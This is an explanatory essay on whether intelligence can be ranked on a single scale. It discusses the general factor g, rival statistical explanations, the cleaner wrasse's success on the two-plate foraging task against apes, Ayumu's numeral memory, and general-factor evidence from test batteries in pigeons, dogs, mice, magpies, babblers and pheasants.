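The general factor in people, *g*, usually accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance in scores on a set of mental tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60% and reports that *g* predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health, and length of life. A school or an employer can therefore learn something useful from one score without knowing what causes it.

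Researchers who tried to do without *g* have also tended to return to it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities instead. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* recounts that people's scores on separate abilities turned out to correlate with each other, and that Thurstone later accepted a general factor above them. In 1993, John Carroll synthesised hundreds of data sets into a model with *g* at the top and broad abilities in a layer below it. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* adds that researchers could extract *g* from almost every data set, but the correlations between tests varied considerably. Tests tended to correlate more strongly if they used the same kind of material, such as numbers or shapes, or required the same operation, such as memorising.

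This is strong evidence that one number can usefully summarise how people differ, but much weaker evidence that the number measures one cause. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that any set of positively correlated measures has a general factor, as a matter of algebra. When Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. A similar figure in real tests therefore adds little to the main finding about people, which is that their scores on different tests correlate.

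Shalizi also suspects that the correlations are partly circular, because test makers accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates well with the existing ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since Spearman found the pattern in school subjects and pitch hearing before IQ tests existed.

The predictive value of *g* doesn't establish a single cause either. Shalizi guesses that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success in life even better than IQ does, but hardly anyone would conclude that one thing causes all three.

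### Rival explanations of the same correlations

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one ability that affects every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares the tests to mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because they all respond to the same temperature. Combining the readings gives a better estimate of that temperature. Spearman thought of the common cause as mental energy. Later researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and brain size, among others, but none has won general acceptance in over a century of research.

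The correlations can also arise without a common ability. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, demonstrated this with dice. If you throw a handful of dice and add them up, then rethrow half of them and total all of them again, the two totals correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because half of the dice keep their values.

Thomson then used 145 dice to represent small independent abilities and assigned them to ten imaginary tests. No die counted in more than five tests, so no ability was common to all ten. Thomson and some students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and the resulting correlations between tests passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. The experiment showed only that the check could not distinguish one common ability from overlapping sets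 of many small ones.

Thomson later developed this into the *sampling model*, in which each test draws at random on a large pool of small abilities. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, derives the correlation it predicts. Suppose there are $N$ independent abilities of equal importance, and two tests draw on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. The tests then share about $p_1p_2N$ abilities, and their expected correlation is

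$$r_{12} = \frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N \times p_2N}} = \sqrt{p_1p_2}$$

If each test draws on 500 of 1,000 abilities, it shares about 250 with any other test, so the correlation between them is about 250/500, or 0.5. Three such tests would give the same correlations as in the earlier example, with a first component that accounts for about 67% of the variance. But ten such tests would have only about one of the 1,000 abilities in common.

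Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance in the first run, though the average over 1,000 runs was 29%. The simulated scores from the first run fitted a single factor better than real scores do, since real test batteries fail statistical checks for having only one factor.

Tredoux objects that the small abilities are just general ability cut into slices, since the model assumes that any of them can help with any test. The objection is partly right. In the example with 1,000 abilities, the sum of a person's abilities correlates with each test at 0.71, the same as the test's loading on the general factor, so people with a high total would tend to do better on every test. But the total combines many separate abilities, so people with different strengths can have the same total, and it has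 no clear meaning for a mind built from a different pool of abilities.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should draw on few abilities. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific skill, whereas a model with widely shared parts seems to predict a general decline. The 2017 paper on network models calls these objections reasonable but says it is unclear how robust the evidence for them is.

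A third explanation, *mutualism*, starts from child development. In the model that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities are uncorrelated at first and then help each other grow. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The comparison they use is a lake, where clean water and varied plant and animal life can go together because they support each other, without any hidden "lake factor". They adapted the equation from models of animal populations:

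$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its rate of growth, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach on its own. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when each ability has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the others:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

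Suppose three abilities have unrelated limits, $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$, that vary equally from person to person, and each ability adds a fifth of its level to each of the others. Solving for the final levels shows that the first ability is proportional to $4K_1 + K_2 + K_3$, and the other two follow the same pattern, so each ability depends mostly on its own limit. The variance of each is proportional to $16+1+1=18$, and the part that any two share is $4+4+1=9$, so the abilities correlate at 9/18, or 0.5. This produces the same table as before, although the model started with no general ability.

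Gilles Gignac objects that *g* is stable from about the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should be weaker in young children. Van der Maas and Kan have replied that Gignac's main premise is wrong. The helping effects in the model can be weak, which is an advantage because training in one skill usually does little for unrelated skills.

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), a newer version of sampling, proposes that tests draw on several general processes that control attention and on processes specific to one area, such as language. Burgoyne (2022) explains that all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of general processes, and tests of the same area correlate more because they also share specific ones. This fits the clusters in real data, which purely random draws from one pool don't explain. Two tests from different areas would correlate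 at 0.5 if the general processes they share accounted for half of the variance in each.

If this theory is right, *g* is a result of test performance, not its cause. Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe IQ as an index of specific abilities. A stock-market index similarly summarises how well companies are doing without causing it.

Correlations alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because each can produce the same correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) think that several are partly true, which seems plausible. Tests overlap in what they require, abilities probably help each other, and some abilities, such as working memory, may matter more than others. People get the same summary score whichever explanation is right, so the choice matters little for ranking them. But it matters a lot for comparing people, fish and AI models, because only the first explanation involves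 a single quantity that other minds might have more or less of.

### One population at a time

A general factor describes how the members of one population differ on one set of tests. It is calculated from correlations, which require variation, so a skill that everyone has equally doesn't affect it. Nearly every adult can follow a simple spoken request, so a test of that skill would contribute almost nothing to *g*, even though no fish could pass it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that test makers usually leave out very easy and very hard questions because scores on them vary too little. But those questions may be the ones that distinguish one kind of mind from another.

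The loadings also come from a particular population. Among people, skill at arithmetic tends to go with a good vocabulary, so a high arithmetic score is some evidence of a high *g*. A pocket calculator does arithmetic almost perfectly and has no vocabulary. One could still score it using the human loadings, but the score would rest on a link between skills that doesn't exist in calculators. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly argue that the ability estimates produced by modern test theory are relative to the population behind them and not properly comparable with estimates from another population, even if both took the same tests.

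*g* also does not measure how general one individual's ability is. A person who scores 85 on every test has a perfectly even profile but a low *g*, while another person may have a higher *g* mainly because of a few outstanding scores. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used adult IQ test, notes that theories of general intelligence treat a statistical construct as something inside each person. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a separate measure of generality for individuals.

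### Could different species share a cause?

Defenders of a single scale can reply that although the statistics describe only one population, the causes behind them may also operate in others. Someone could discover temperature from the agreement between thermometers in one city, and the concept would still apply on other planets. If *g* in people comes from, say, the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, then other animals, which also have nerve cells, could have more or less of it.

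Evolution might also favour breadth in many species. Brains use a lot of energy, so an animal can't be good at everything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reason that if three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, a species that copes with the two easy ones is more likely to thrive than a species that copes only with the hard one. They also cite evidence of general factors in some other animals.

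The statistics do not rule out a shared cause. But similar pressures can produce broad ability in different ways, so finding a general factor in each of two species would not show that both factors had the same cause. A defender of a single ranking would need to identify the cause, measure it directly in different kinds of minds, and show that it predicts how well all of them perform. Brain size is easy to measure, and Tredoux puts its correlation with intelligence at about 0.4 among human adults, but ranking species by brain size would place elephants and sperm whales above people. AI models have no nerve cells, so a cause they shared with animals would have to be more abstract, such as how efficiently a system learns.

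## What do animals do better than people or apes, and what follows?

A general factor is relative to one population, so giving several species the same task is a more direct way to compare them. If intelligence were a single quantity and tasks measured it closely, the same species should do best on almost every task. But researchers have found tasks on which the expected order reverses, and one of the best-studied comes from the coral reef.

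The bluestreak cleaner wrasse keeps a small territory, where larger fish, its "clients", come to be cleaned. Resident clients can reach only one cleaner, while visitors range more widely and will go to a rival if they have to wait. When a visitor and a resident arrive together, the cleaner does best to serve the visitor first, because the resident will still be there afterwards.

### The two-plate task

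Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this situation into a laboratory task. The animal sees two plates that look different but carry the same food in the same amount. The experimenter removes the "ephemeral" plate if the animal eats from the "permanent" plate first, but leaves the permanent plate until the animal has eaten from it. The animal therefore gets two pieces of food if it starts with the ephemeral plate and only one if it doesn't. The first piece is the same either way, so the animal has to connect its first choice with what happens after it has eaten.

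Each animal had up to ten sessions of ten trials. To pass, it had to choose the ephemeral plate first in at least nine trials of one session, eight in each of two consecutive sessions, or seven in each of three consecutive sessions. The capuchin monkeys had a slightly different rule at first. All six adult wrasses passed, in a median of 4.5 sessions. The experimenters then swapped the roles of the two plates to see whether the animals that had passed could relearn the task.

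| Animals | Learned within 100 trials | Relearned after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner wrasse | 1 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Orangutans | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The capuchins and three of the orangutans reached the second stage only because the experimenters first made the task easier for them. Once there, the capuchins did about as well as the fish.

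The groups are small, and the pass mark is fairly lenient. An animal choosing at random would have about a 14% chance of meeting one of the three criteria within ten sessions. If four animals chose at random, two or more would pass about one time in ten, so the chimpanzees' result could be partly luck. Luck can't plausibly explain the adult fish's results, because six animals choosing at random would all pass less than one time in 100,000.

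### Why the fish find it easy

Salwiczek and colleagues offer two explanations for the fish's success, and neither requires a fish to be cleverer than an ape. One is that the adults had practice. A cleaner wrasse has more than 2,000 interactions a day with clients, and in a field study adults had to choose between a visitor and a resident more than twice an hour. The wild-caught adults may already have had a rule for such choices when they arrived in the laboratory. Juveniles meet far fewer visitors, and only one of the seven juveniles passed.

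The other explanation is that the fish treated the plates as clients. When a plate returned, the fish stroked it, as cleaners do on the reef to make up with a client or persuade it to stay. If losing a plate felt like losing a client, a wrong choice would have been a stronger punishment for the fish than for the primates, which had grown up in captivity with food several times a day.

The apes also disliked the procedure. They walked off when they had to wait five minutes between trials, so the experimenters cut the wait to 90 seconds. In later sessions, the apes hit or grabbed the trays and often refused to take part. Salwiczek and colleagues blame this frustration for the apes' poor relearning, since apes are usually good at relearning tasks and some of these individuals had done well on them before.

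The evidence that practice matters is suggestive but not conclusive. The juveniles were younger as well as less experienced, and they did the task at a different site with longer gaps between trials. Salwiczek and colleagues also tested two adults of a related species, though two fish are too few to be strong evidence. This species roams in search of clients, so it rarely faces the same choice. One fish failed to learn in 200 trials, and the other learned but could not relearn.

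A computer model shows more exactly what a learner needs. In Prat, Bshary and Lotem (2022), in *Modelling how cleaner fish approach an ephemeral reward task*, a simulated cleaner keeps track of the average amount of food that it credits to visitors, $f_V$, and to residents, $f_R$. Faced with one of each, it picks the visitor with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_V-f_R)}}$$

A very simple learner credits each client only with the food from that client. Both averages are 1, so it picks at random forever. If it also credits each client with the food that came immediately afterwards, a visitor followed by a resident earns a credit of 2, a resident still earns 1, and the probability of choosing the visitor rises to about 73%. So the laboratory task only requires the learner to link a choice to the next event as well as to its immediate result.

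The reef is harder, because two residents or two visitors can also arrive together. Suppose half of all pairs are mixed, a quarter are two residents and a quarter are two visitors, and a visitor that isn't served first always leaves. A cleaner that starts by choosing at random gets two meals when it serves the visitor first in a mixed pair, but only one when it serves the first of two visitors, for an average of 1.5. Serving a resident first gets it one meal in a mixed pair and two in a pair of residents, which also averages 1.5. The cleaner therefore sees no difference between the two kinds of client, even though choosing the visitor in a mixed pair gets it twice as many meals.

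To solve this version, the simulated fish has to treat "a visitor, then a resident" as a unit with its own value, which psychologists call chunking. Prat and colleagues found that a fish must form such units neither too readily nor too reluctantly, and that the best balance depends on the local mix of clients. Natural selection may therefore have acted mainly on that balance. If so, the wrasse has a common kind of learning tuned to an unusual problem, and its success on the two plates is poor evidence of how well it would learn anything else.

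### Parrots, pigeons and people

If the wrasse's way of life explains its success, animals with other ways of life should struggle with the task, and most do. In *From learning to reversal learning*, Prétôt, Miller and Leyden (2025) gave it to 14 dottybacks, small reef fish that hunt instead of cleaning other fish. Three passed within 100 trials, close to the two or so expected from random choice, so being a reef fish doesn't by itself explain the wrasse's success.

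Prétôt and colleagues also compare the dottybacks with 14 cleaner wrasses from Moorea, in French Polynesia, that had been tested earlier. Nine of the 14 passed, and only two of those nine relearned the task after the swap. The perfect record of the Philippine fish in the 2012 experiment therefore overstates how reliably the species succeeds. Cleaners from crowded reefs tend to do better than those from sparsely populated ones, which fits the idea that practice matters.

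Grey parrots are a problem for the ecological explanation. *Can Grey Parrots (Psittacus erithacus) Succeed on a "Complex" Foraging Task* (Pepperberg and Hartsfield, 2014) reported that three parrots did about as well as the fish. According to Lafeber's *Inside Pepperberg's Lab*, they learned the task in under 30 trials and relearned it in under 50. Parrots don't feed by cleaning other animals, and their lives and brains are more like those of primates than those of wrasses. Three parrots, at least one of them from a research laboratory, are a small and unusual sample, but a good explanation of performance on the task should cover them too.

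Pepperberg and Hartsfield suggested that hands explain the difference. A primate may try to grab both pieces of food at once, while a parrot or a fish has to choose with its mouth. Zentall, Case and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Ephemeral Reward Task* that pigeons are a good test of this idea because they also have only a beak to choose with. But the pigeons did worse than chance, because they came to prefer the plate that gave them less.

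Pigeons probably learn the wrong preference because they favour whichever plate has gone with food most often or most recently. A pigeon that tries each plate first once gets food from the permanent plate both times and from the ephemeral plate only once, and every trial ends with food from the permanent plate. To test this explanation, Zentall and colleagues changed the colour of the permanent option after a correct first choice, so that the second reward no longer counted in its favour. The pigeons then chose the two options about equally.

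In a further change, Zentall and colleagues made the pigeons wait 20 seconds between their choice and the first reward. By the end of 400 trials, the birds were choosing correctly 90% of the time. Rats, which had shown no preference after more than 800 trials of the ordinary version, also learned with the delay. Zentall and colleagues suspect that food within immediate reach provokes an impulsive choice, and that a delay weakens the impulse and makes the two rewards seem to belong together.

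Capuchins improved with smaller changes to the task. In *Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates*, Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016) marked the better option by the colour of the food instead of the plate. In another version, they hid the food behind the plates. The monkeys did better on both, apparently because they had been looking at the food rather than the plates in the original task.

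Many people who tried a version of the task also never learned to choose the better option. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a wrong answer, since one choice is good and the other is slightly better. Nobody would conclude from this that people are less intelligent than a wrasse, so it would be inconsistent to conclude the same about chimpanzees from this kind of result.

### What the same fish can't do

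We might expect a species that outdoes apes on one task to do well on related ones. Cleaner wrasse, for example, might have good working memory, because they would benefit from remembering which parts of a client fish they had already searched. Bonin, Manrique and Bshary (2025) designed four experiments around this idea in *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages*.

One experiment tested five fish in an arena with four openings, each leading to a compartment with a piece of prawn. After each visit the fish had to swim back to the start and choose again, so a fish that remembered its earlier choices would avoid the empty compartments. A fish choosing at random would get its second choice right 75% of the time, its first three choices right 37.5% of the time and all four right about 9% of the time. The five fish matched those figures almost exactly. Chimpanzees have managed a similar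 search task with boxes.

In another experiment, a fish ate from the back of one plate and then, five to ten seconds later, had to choose the other plate to get more. Over 1,038 trials, 23 fish chose correctly 52.3% of the time, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. A fish could have solved this task by avoiding the plate that looked more familiar, so the fish failed to use even this simple shortcut.

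The wrasse also does poorly on an abstract test of "same" and "different". In *Cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus perform above chance in a "matching-to-sample" experiment*, Aellen, Siebeck and Bshary (2022) showed six fish a symbol and rewarded them for picking the matching one from a pair. Each symbol appeared in only one trial, so the fish had to learn the general rule. They were right 57% of the time, a little above chance, and didn't improve with experience.

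Bonin and colleagues doubt that cleaner wrasses have working memory, and they note that the result fits an earlier failure to find a general factor in the species. They acknowledge that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. In an earlier experiment, cleaners remembered which plate they had inspected 2.5 to 15 minutes before. Perhaps clients on the reef usually return after minutes rather than seconds, so cleaners have no use for remembering over the shorter interval.

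Anyone who attributes the apes' failures to something other than a lack of ability should consider similar explanations for the fish. Training the fish to use the arena took 15 days, and three of the eight never got used to it. The experimenters also had to stop some trials because the fish lingered in the corridors or tried to enter the wrong way. But the fish failed in several very different set-ups, including simple ones, so a problem with one apparatus is a less likely explanation.

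Bonin and colleagues suggest a way to explain both the fish's successes and its failures. An animal can meet a need with better cognitive abilities or with more opportunities to learn, and a cleaner fish has between 800 and 3,000 chances to learn every day. A small animal that faces the same few problems thousands of times may do better with good habits for them than with a resource-intensive ability to handle new ones.

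### Ayumu's memory for numerals

In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, had beaten human adults at a memory test. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at scattered positions on a touch screen, and white squares then covered them. Participants had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) report that when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, the average human score fell to about 38%, while Ayumu's score hardly changed.

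Videos of Ayumu spread widely. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quotes a viewer who said, "I am dumber than a chimp." The viewer was judging overall intelligence by one task, and even the result on that task was doubtful.

Ayumu had practised a version of the task without time pressure and then had many sessions on the real one, while the nine people had no practice. When Silberberg and Kearns let two people practise, their accuracy matched Ayumu's. In 2010, the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two university students substantially outperformed Ayumu after adequate training. Collins quotes their criticism in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, which corrects an earlier blog post whose title gave the opposite score.

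The only way to find out whether the difference lies in the species or in the training is to give people as much practice as the chimpanzee had. Matsuzawa was unimpressed by such replies, and New Hampshire Public Radio wondered why scientists would bother training to beat a chimpanzee. The replies show that some humans can do what Ayumu does, but comparing two motivated people with one exceptional animal can't establish which species is better on average.

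It is also unclear which ability the task measures. Inoue and Matsuzawa described it as working memory and compared it to eidetic imagery, an unusually detailed visual memory that is more common in children than in adults. These may be different abilities, because Bonin and colleagues use a definition in which working memory involves doing something with the information. They also cite several researchers who think a subject could solve this task by consulting a mental picture. If they're right, Ayumu's score is evidence of a vivid visual memory and has less bearing on the kind of memory that correlates with *g* in people.

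Matsuzawa suggested that chimpanzees might need such a skill when they arrive at a large fig tree, where it helps to see at a glance where the ripe fruit is and where the high-ranking males are sitting. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* also reports his speculation that our ancestors gave up some of this memory as they evolved language. The first idea is plausible, but the second assumes that people have lost the ability, which is hard to reconcile with students recovering it through practice.

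Some chimpanzees excel at this test, but Matsuzawa's later work found chimpanzees worse than people at imitation, at matching things across senses, and at understanding that if a symbol stands for an object, the object also goes with the symbol.

### Why an animal can fail a test it could pass

The capuchins that couldn't learn the two-plate task until its cue changed illustrate a general problem that Euan Macphail made central to comparative psychology in the 1980s. An animal may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it can't see the difference between the stimuli, can't easily make the required movement, isn't hungry enough, or is afraid of the equipment. Macphail called these other influences contextual variables. They differ between species, and no experimenter can fully match them. For example, there is no way to tell whether a chimpanzee wants a banana slice as much as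 a wrasse wants a crumb of prawn.

Macphail could defend the null hypothesis that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent by asking, whenever one species failed where another succeeded, whether a contextual variable explained the difference. Usually nobody had ruled that out. The argument is a good warning against reading a failure as a lack of ability. It is less satisfactory as a defence of the hypothesis, because someone can always suggest another variable, so no finite series of failures would count against it. As a practical remedy, Bitterman proposed varying the hunger, the reward and the apparatus to see whether the difference between the species persists.

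Small changes to a test can make a large difference to how well an animal does. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to use a stick to get food out of a transparent tube without letting it fall into a trap. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* notes that great apes did better when the tube was wider, which gave them more ways to use the stick. Guppies had compared numbers with remarkable accuracy while foraging, but *Experimental setting affects the performance* reports that most of them couldn't tell two from three when they had to choose between sets of dots on a screen.

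Success can be misleading in the same way. Chimpanzees that had learned to get food past the trap tended to keep pushing the food away from it even after the experimenters had turned the trap upside down, so it could no longer catch anything. They may have learned a rule about which way to push the food rather than how traps work.

Halina gives a more extreme example in *Kinds of Intelligence*. From the 1970s, some American arcades had chickens that played noughts and crosses against customers and almost never lost. A computer chose the moves, and the chicken pecked a switch whenever a light came on. Halina recommends studying how an animal reaches a solution, including its errors, instead of only counting successes. By that standard, the most informative results in the two-plate studies are the pigeons' preference for the wrong option and the effect of the delay, because both show what the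 birds were learning.

### Comparisons that control for motivation

Macphail's objection is strongest when one species does worse than another on a single test. It is weaker when their order reverses between two similar tests, because an animal that is frightened, bored or clumsy with the apparatus should do badly on both.

Salwiczek and colleagues call the link between spatial memory and food storing in the crow family a classic example of ability following ecology. Clark's nutcracker, a member of this family, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in the autumn and lives on them through the winter. Its relatives the pinyon jay, the scrub jay and the Mexican jay also store food, but they depend on it to different degrees.

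In 1995, Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil, Russell Balda and Patrick Nims compared the four species in a test chamber. A bird saw a sample, waited, and then had to peck whichever of two options differed from it. In one version the options differed in position, and in the other they differed in colour. The nutcrackers were the best at remembering positions, but some of the jays did better than them with colours, and the order of the species no longer followed their dependence on stored food.

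The two versions used the same kind of chamber, the same response and the same kind of reward, so a general lack of motivation can't explain why the nutcrackers fell behind on one of them. The species may differ in how well they see colours or how much attention they pay to them, but that would also be a specific difference rather than one in some general ability.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2007, giving physical and social problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical problems involved keeping track of hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding how tools work. The social problems included learning a solution by watching someone and working out what another person was trying to do. Children and chimpanzees each solved about 68% of the physical problems. On the social problems, the children scored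 about 74%, roughly twice the apes' score.

The children tie with the chimpanzees on one average and beat them on the other, so they dominate and the result isn't crossed. Even so, a single quantity doesn't explain the pattern well, because children with much more of it should also have been ahead on the physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues proposed that humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, which later give them access to all the knowledge in their culture. That would explain how a child can match a chimpanzee on physical problems at age two and be far ahead by school age.

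Critics objected that the social problems favoured the children, because a human adult tested both them and the apes. The objection is fair and could explain part of the gap. It applies less to the physical problems, where the children also had a human tester but did no better than the chimpanzees.

### What a crossed result proves

If one species does better on one task, another does better on a second, and both differences are real, their scores on the two tasks don't rank either species above the other.

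The nutcrackers and jays meet that description best, because they did both tasks under nearly the same conditions. The wrasse and the chimpanzee probably meet it too, but the evidence is weaker. The two species did different versions of the two-plate task, only four chimpanzees took part, and no experiment has yet given them the same test of working memory. Ayumu is the weakest case, because the chimpanzee's lead over people disappears when they have had comparable practice.

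A crossed result doesn't make two species equally intelligent, and it doesn't refute the idea that one of them has much broader abilities. Imagine ten tasks scored out of 100. A chimpanzee beats a wrasse by 30 points on each of nine, and loses by 50 on the two-plate task. If that task has weight $w$ and the others share the rest, then

$$\text{chimpanzee's lead} = 30(1-w) - 50w = 30 - 80w$$

The fish comes out ahead only if $w$ is more than 37.5%, and it's hard to justify giving one foraging problem so much weight. Most people who rank the chimpanzee higher are probably relying on something like this calculation, and for a broad range of human purposes it may well be right. But the result also depends on the choice of the nine tasks. Human researchers tend to pick problems that they recognise as problems, such as using tools, counting and finding hidden objects. If the tasks were ten problems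 that cleaner fish face every day, the fish might win more of them than the chimpanzee.

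## Is there a general factor in other animals?

Crossed results show that the order of two species can reverse from one task to the next, but not how common this is. Animals that do well on one task may still generally do well on others, and the wrasse and the chimpanzee could be an exception.

Such a tendency could exist among individuals within a species or across species, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Across mammals, large species such as elephants live longer than small ones such as mice, but large dog breeds die younger than small ones. Similarly, pigeons that learn quickly might have better memories than other pigeons, even if quick-learning species don't have better memories than other species.

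### Test batteries within one species

Researchers look for a general factor within a species by giving the same animals several tasks and checking whether the scores correlate, as psychologists do with people. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested 22 pigeons on a touchscreen, although not every bird did every task. The birds matched pictures of animals with pictures of food, kept relearning which of two colours earned a reward, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecked a circle when it lit up.

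The result depended on this last task, which measured reaction time. The scores formed two components when it was included, accounting for 36% and 32% of the variance. When Flaim and Blaisdell removed it, all the remaining measures loaded positively on one component, which accounted for about 45%. They had good reason to run both analyses, since the task may have measured how fast the birds moved rather than how fast they decided. But the picture-matching task contributed little to this single component, and none of the correlations between tasks was statistically significant.

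The evidence from dogs is stronger. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, gave 129 dogs seven tasks. The final analysis kept five, which fell into two groups. One group involved solving problems alone, such as getting food out of a box or remembering where food was, and the other involved learning from a person, for instance that eye contact earned a treat. Scores on the two groups correlated at 0.47, and the first factor accounted for 30% of the variance.

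A model with a common factor above the two groups fitted the data best, but with only two groups, such a factor reflects only the correlation between them. Dogs with higher common scores also needed fewer trials to learn a separate task about two weeks later, which is better evidence for the factor. The dogs' common scores also stayed fairly stable for more than two years.

Results in mice are mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell report that Louis Matzel and colleagues repeatedly found that a single factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance in a battery of five learning tasks, and that mice with high scores also had better working memory. However, *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which six measures from 60 mice split into three separate pairs.

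Blackburn and colleagues tested wild Western Australian magpies on four tasks. The birds learned which shade of a colour marked a piece of cheese, remembered which of eight wells held cheese, chose between larger and smaller amounts, and searched for cheese after watching a person hide it. Among the 36 birds that finished all four tasks, the first component accounted for 41% of the variance. The task in which the birds watched a person hide cheese loaded only weakly on this component and dominated a second one.

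In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) tested 38 southern pied babblers, another wild bird, on three tasks. The first component accounted for 59.5% of the variance, the highest share in these batteries.

### What the percentages mean

Those figures look much like the 40 to 50% that *g* usually accounts for in people. The comparison is misleading, though, because the share depends on the number of tasks as well as on how strongly they correlate. If $k$ tasks all correlate with each other at $r$, the first component accounts for

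$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the variance. With four tasks, it therefore accounts for 25% even if the tasks are completely unrelated, and a correlation of only 0.2 raises this to 40%. A battery of 12 tests, which is closer to the size of a full IQ test, would need correlations of about 0.35 to reach the same 40%.

| Animals | Number tested | Measures | First component | If the measures were unrelated |
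|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons, without reaction time | up to 22 | 4 | about 45% | 25% |
| Dogs | 129 | 5 | 43% | 20% |
| Magpies | 36 | 4 | 41% | 25% |
| Pied babblers | 38 | 3 | 60% | 33% |

The figure for dogs is higher here than the 30% that Bognár and colleagues report because their method excludes the variance unique to each task. The values in the last column are minimums, since chance correlations in a small sample further raise the first component's share of the variance.

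A single strong correlation can produce most of a large component. In the babblers, only two of the three tasks correlated significantly, at 0.65. If the third task had been uncorrelated with both, the first component would still have accounted for $(1+0.65)/3$, or 55%, of the variance. The two tasks were also similar. In the first, the bird learned which of two lids covered a mealworm, and in the second it learned that the worm had moved to the other lid. Babblers with lower overall scores raised more young per year, so the factor doesn't look like a general advantage in life.

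The average correlation between tasks is a better guide than the first component's share of the variance, because it doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) found an average correlation of 0.18 in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, a meta-analysis of studies on non-human animals. In a battery of 12 tests that all correlated at 0.18, the first component would explain only about 25% of the variance.

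But the true correlation between abilities may be higher than 0.18, because an animal's score on a given day depends partly on luck and mood, and this noise weakens the measured correlation. If animals' scores on two runs of the same task correlated at 0.5 for every task in the battery, an underlying correlation of 0.36 between two abilities would appear as 0.18. According to *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, researchers often don't know how precise their tasks are, so they can't tell whether a low correlation means that two tasks draw on different abilities or that the tasks are poor measures.

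### How the choice of tasks can create a factor

Most tasks for animals use food as a reward, and many require learning which colour or place goes with the food. A general factor could therefore appear because some animals are better at this one kind of learning, or are hungrier or bolder. Thomson had already shown with dice that tests can correlate because they have some components in common.

In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) analysed the scores of 111 young pheasants on four tasks that tested only associative learning. The birds learned that green rather than blue marked a mealworm, then learned the reverse, and then did the same with yellow and pink. One factor accounted for 36% of the variance in scores, similar to the share that researchers have attributed to *g* in other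 birds. Van Horik's team called this factor *a*, for associative learning.

Even the tasks measuring this narrower ability were only weakly correlated. A bird's speed at learning the first pair of colours correlated at only 0.06 with its speed at learning the second pair, although the tasks were otherwise the same. The six correlations among the four tasks averaged 0.13, which is enough to produce a first component that explains about 35% of the variance.

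The same group had also tried a broader battery, in which 31 pheasants completed nine tasks (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018, *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*). The additions were spatial learning, memory, catching a moving worm, getting food from under paper, and reaching food inside a transparent tube. The full battery produced no factor stronger than shuffled scores would.

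The researchers then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks from the nine. Fourteen sets produced a statistically significant factor, which accounted for 29 to 36% of the variance. Random scores would be expected to produce about four such sets, although this comparison is rough because the sets overlap so much. Whether a study using six of these tasks could report evidence for general intelligence in pheasants would therefore have depended on which six it used.

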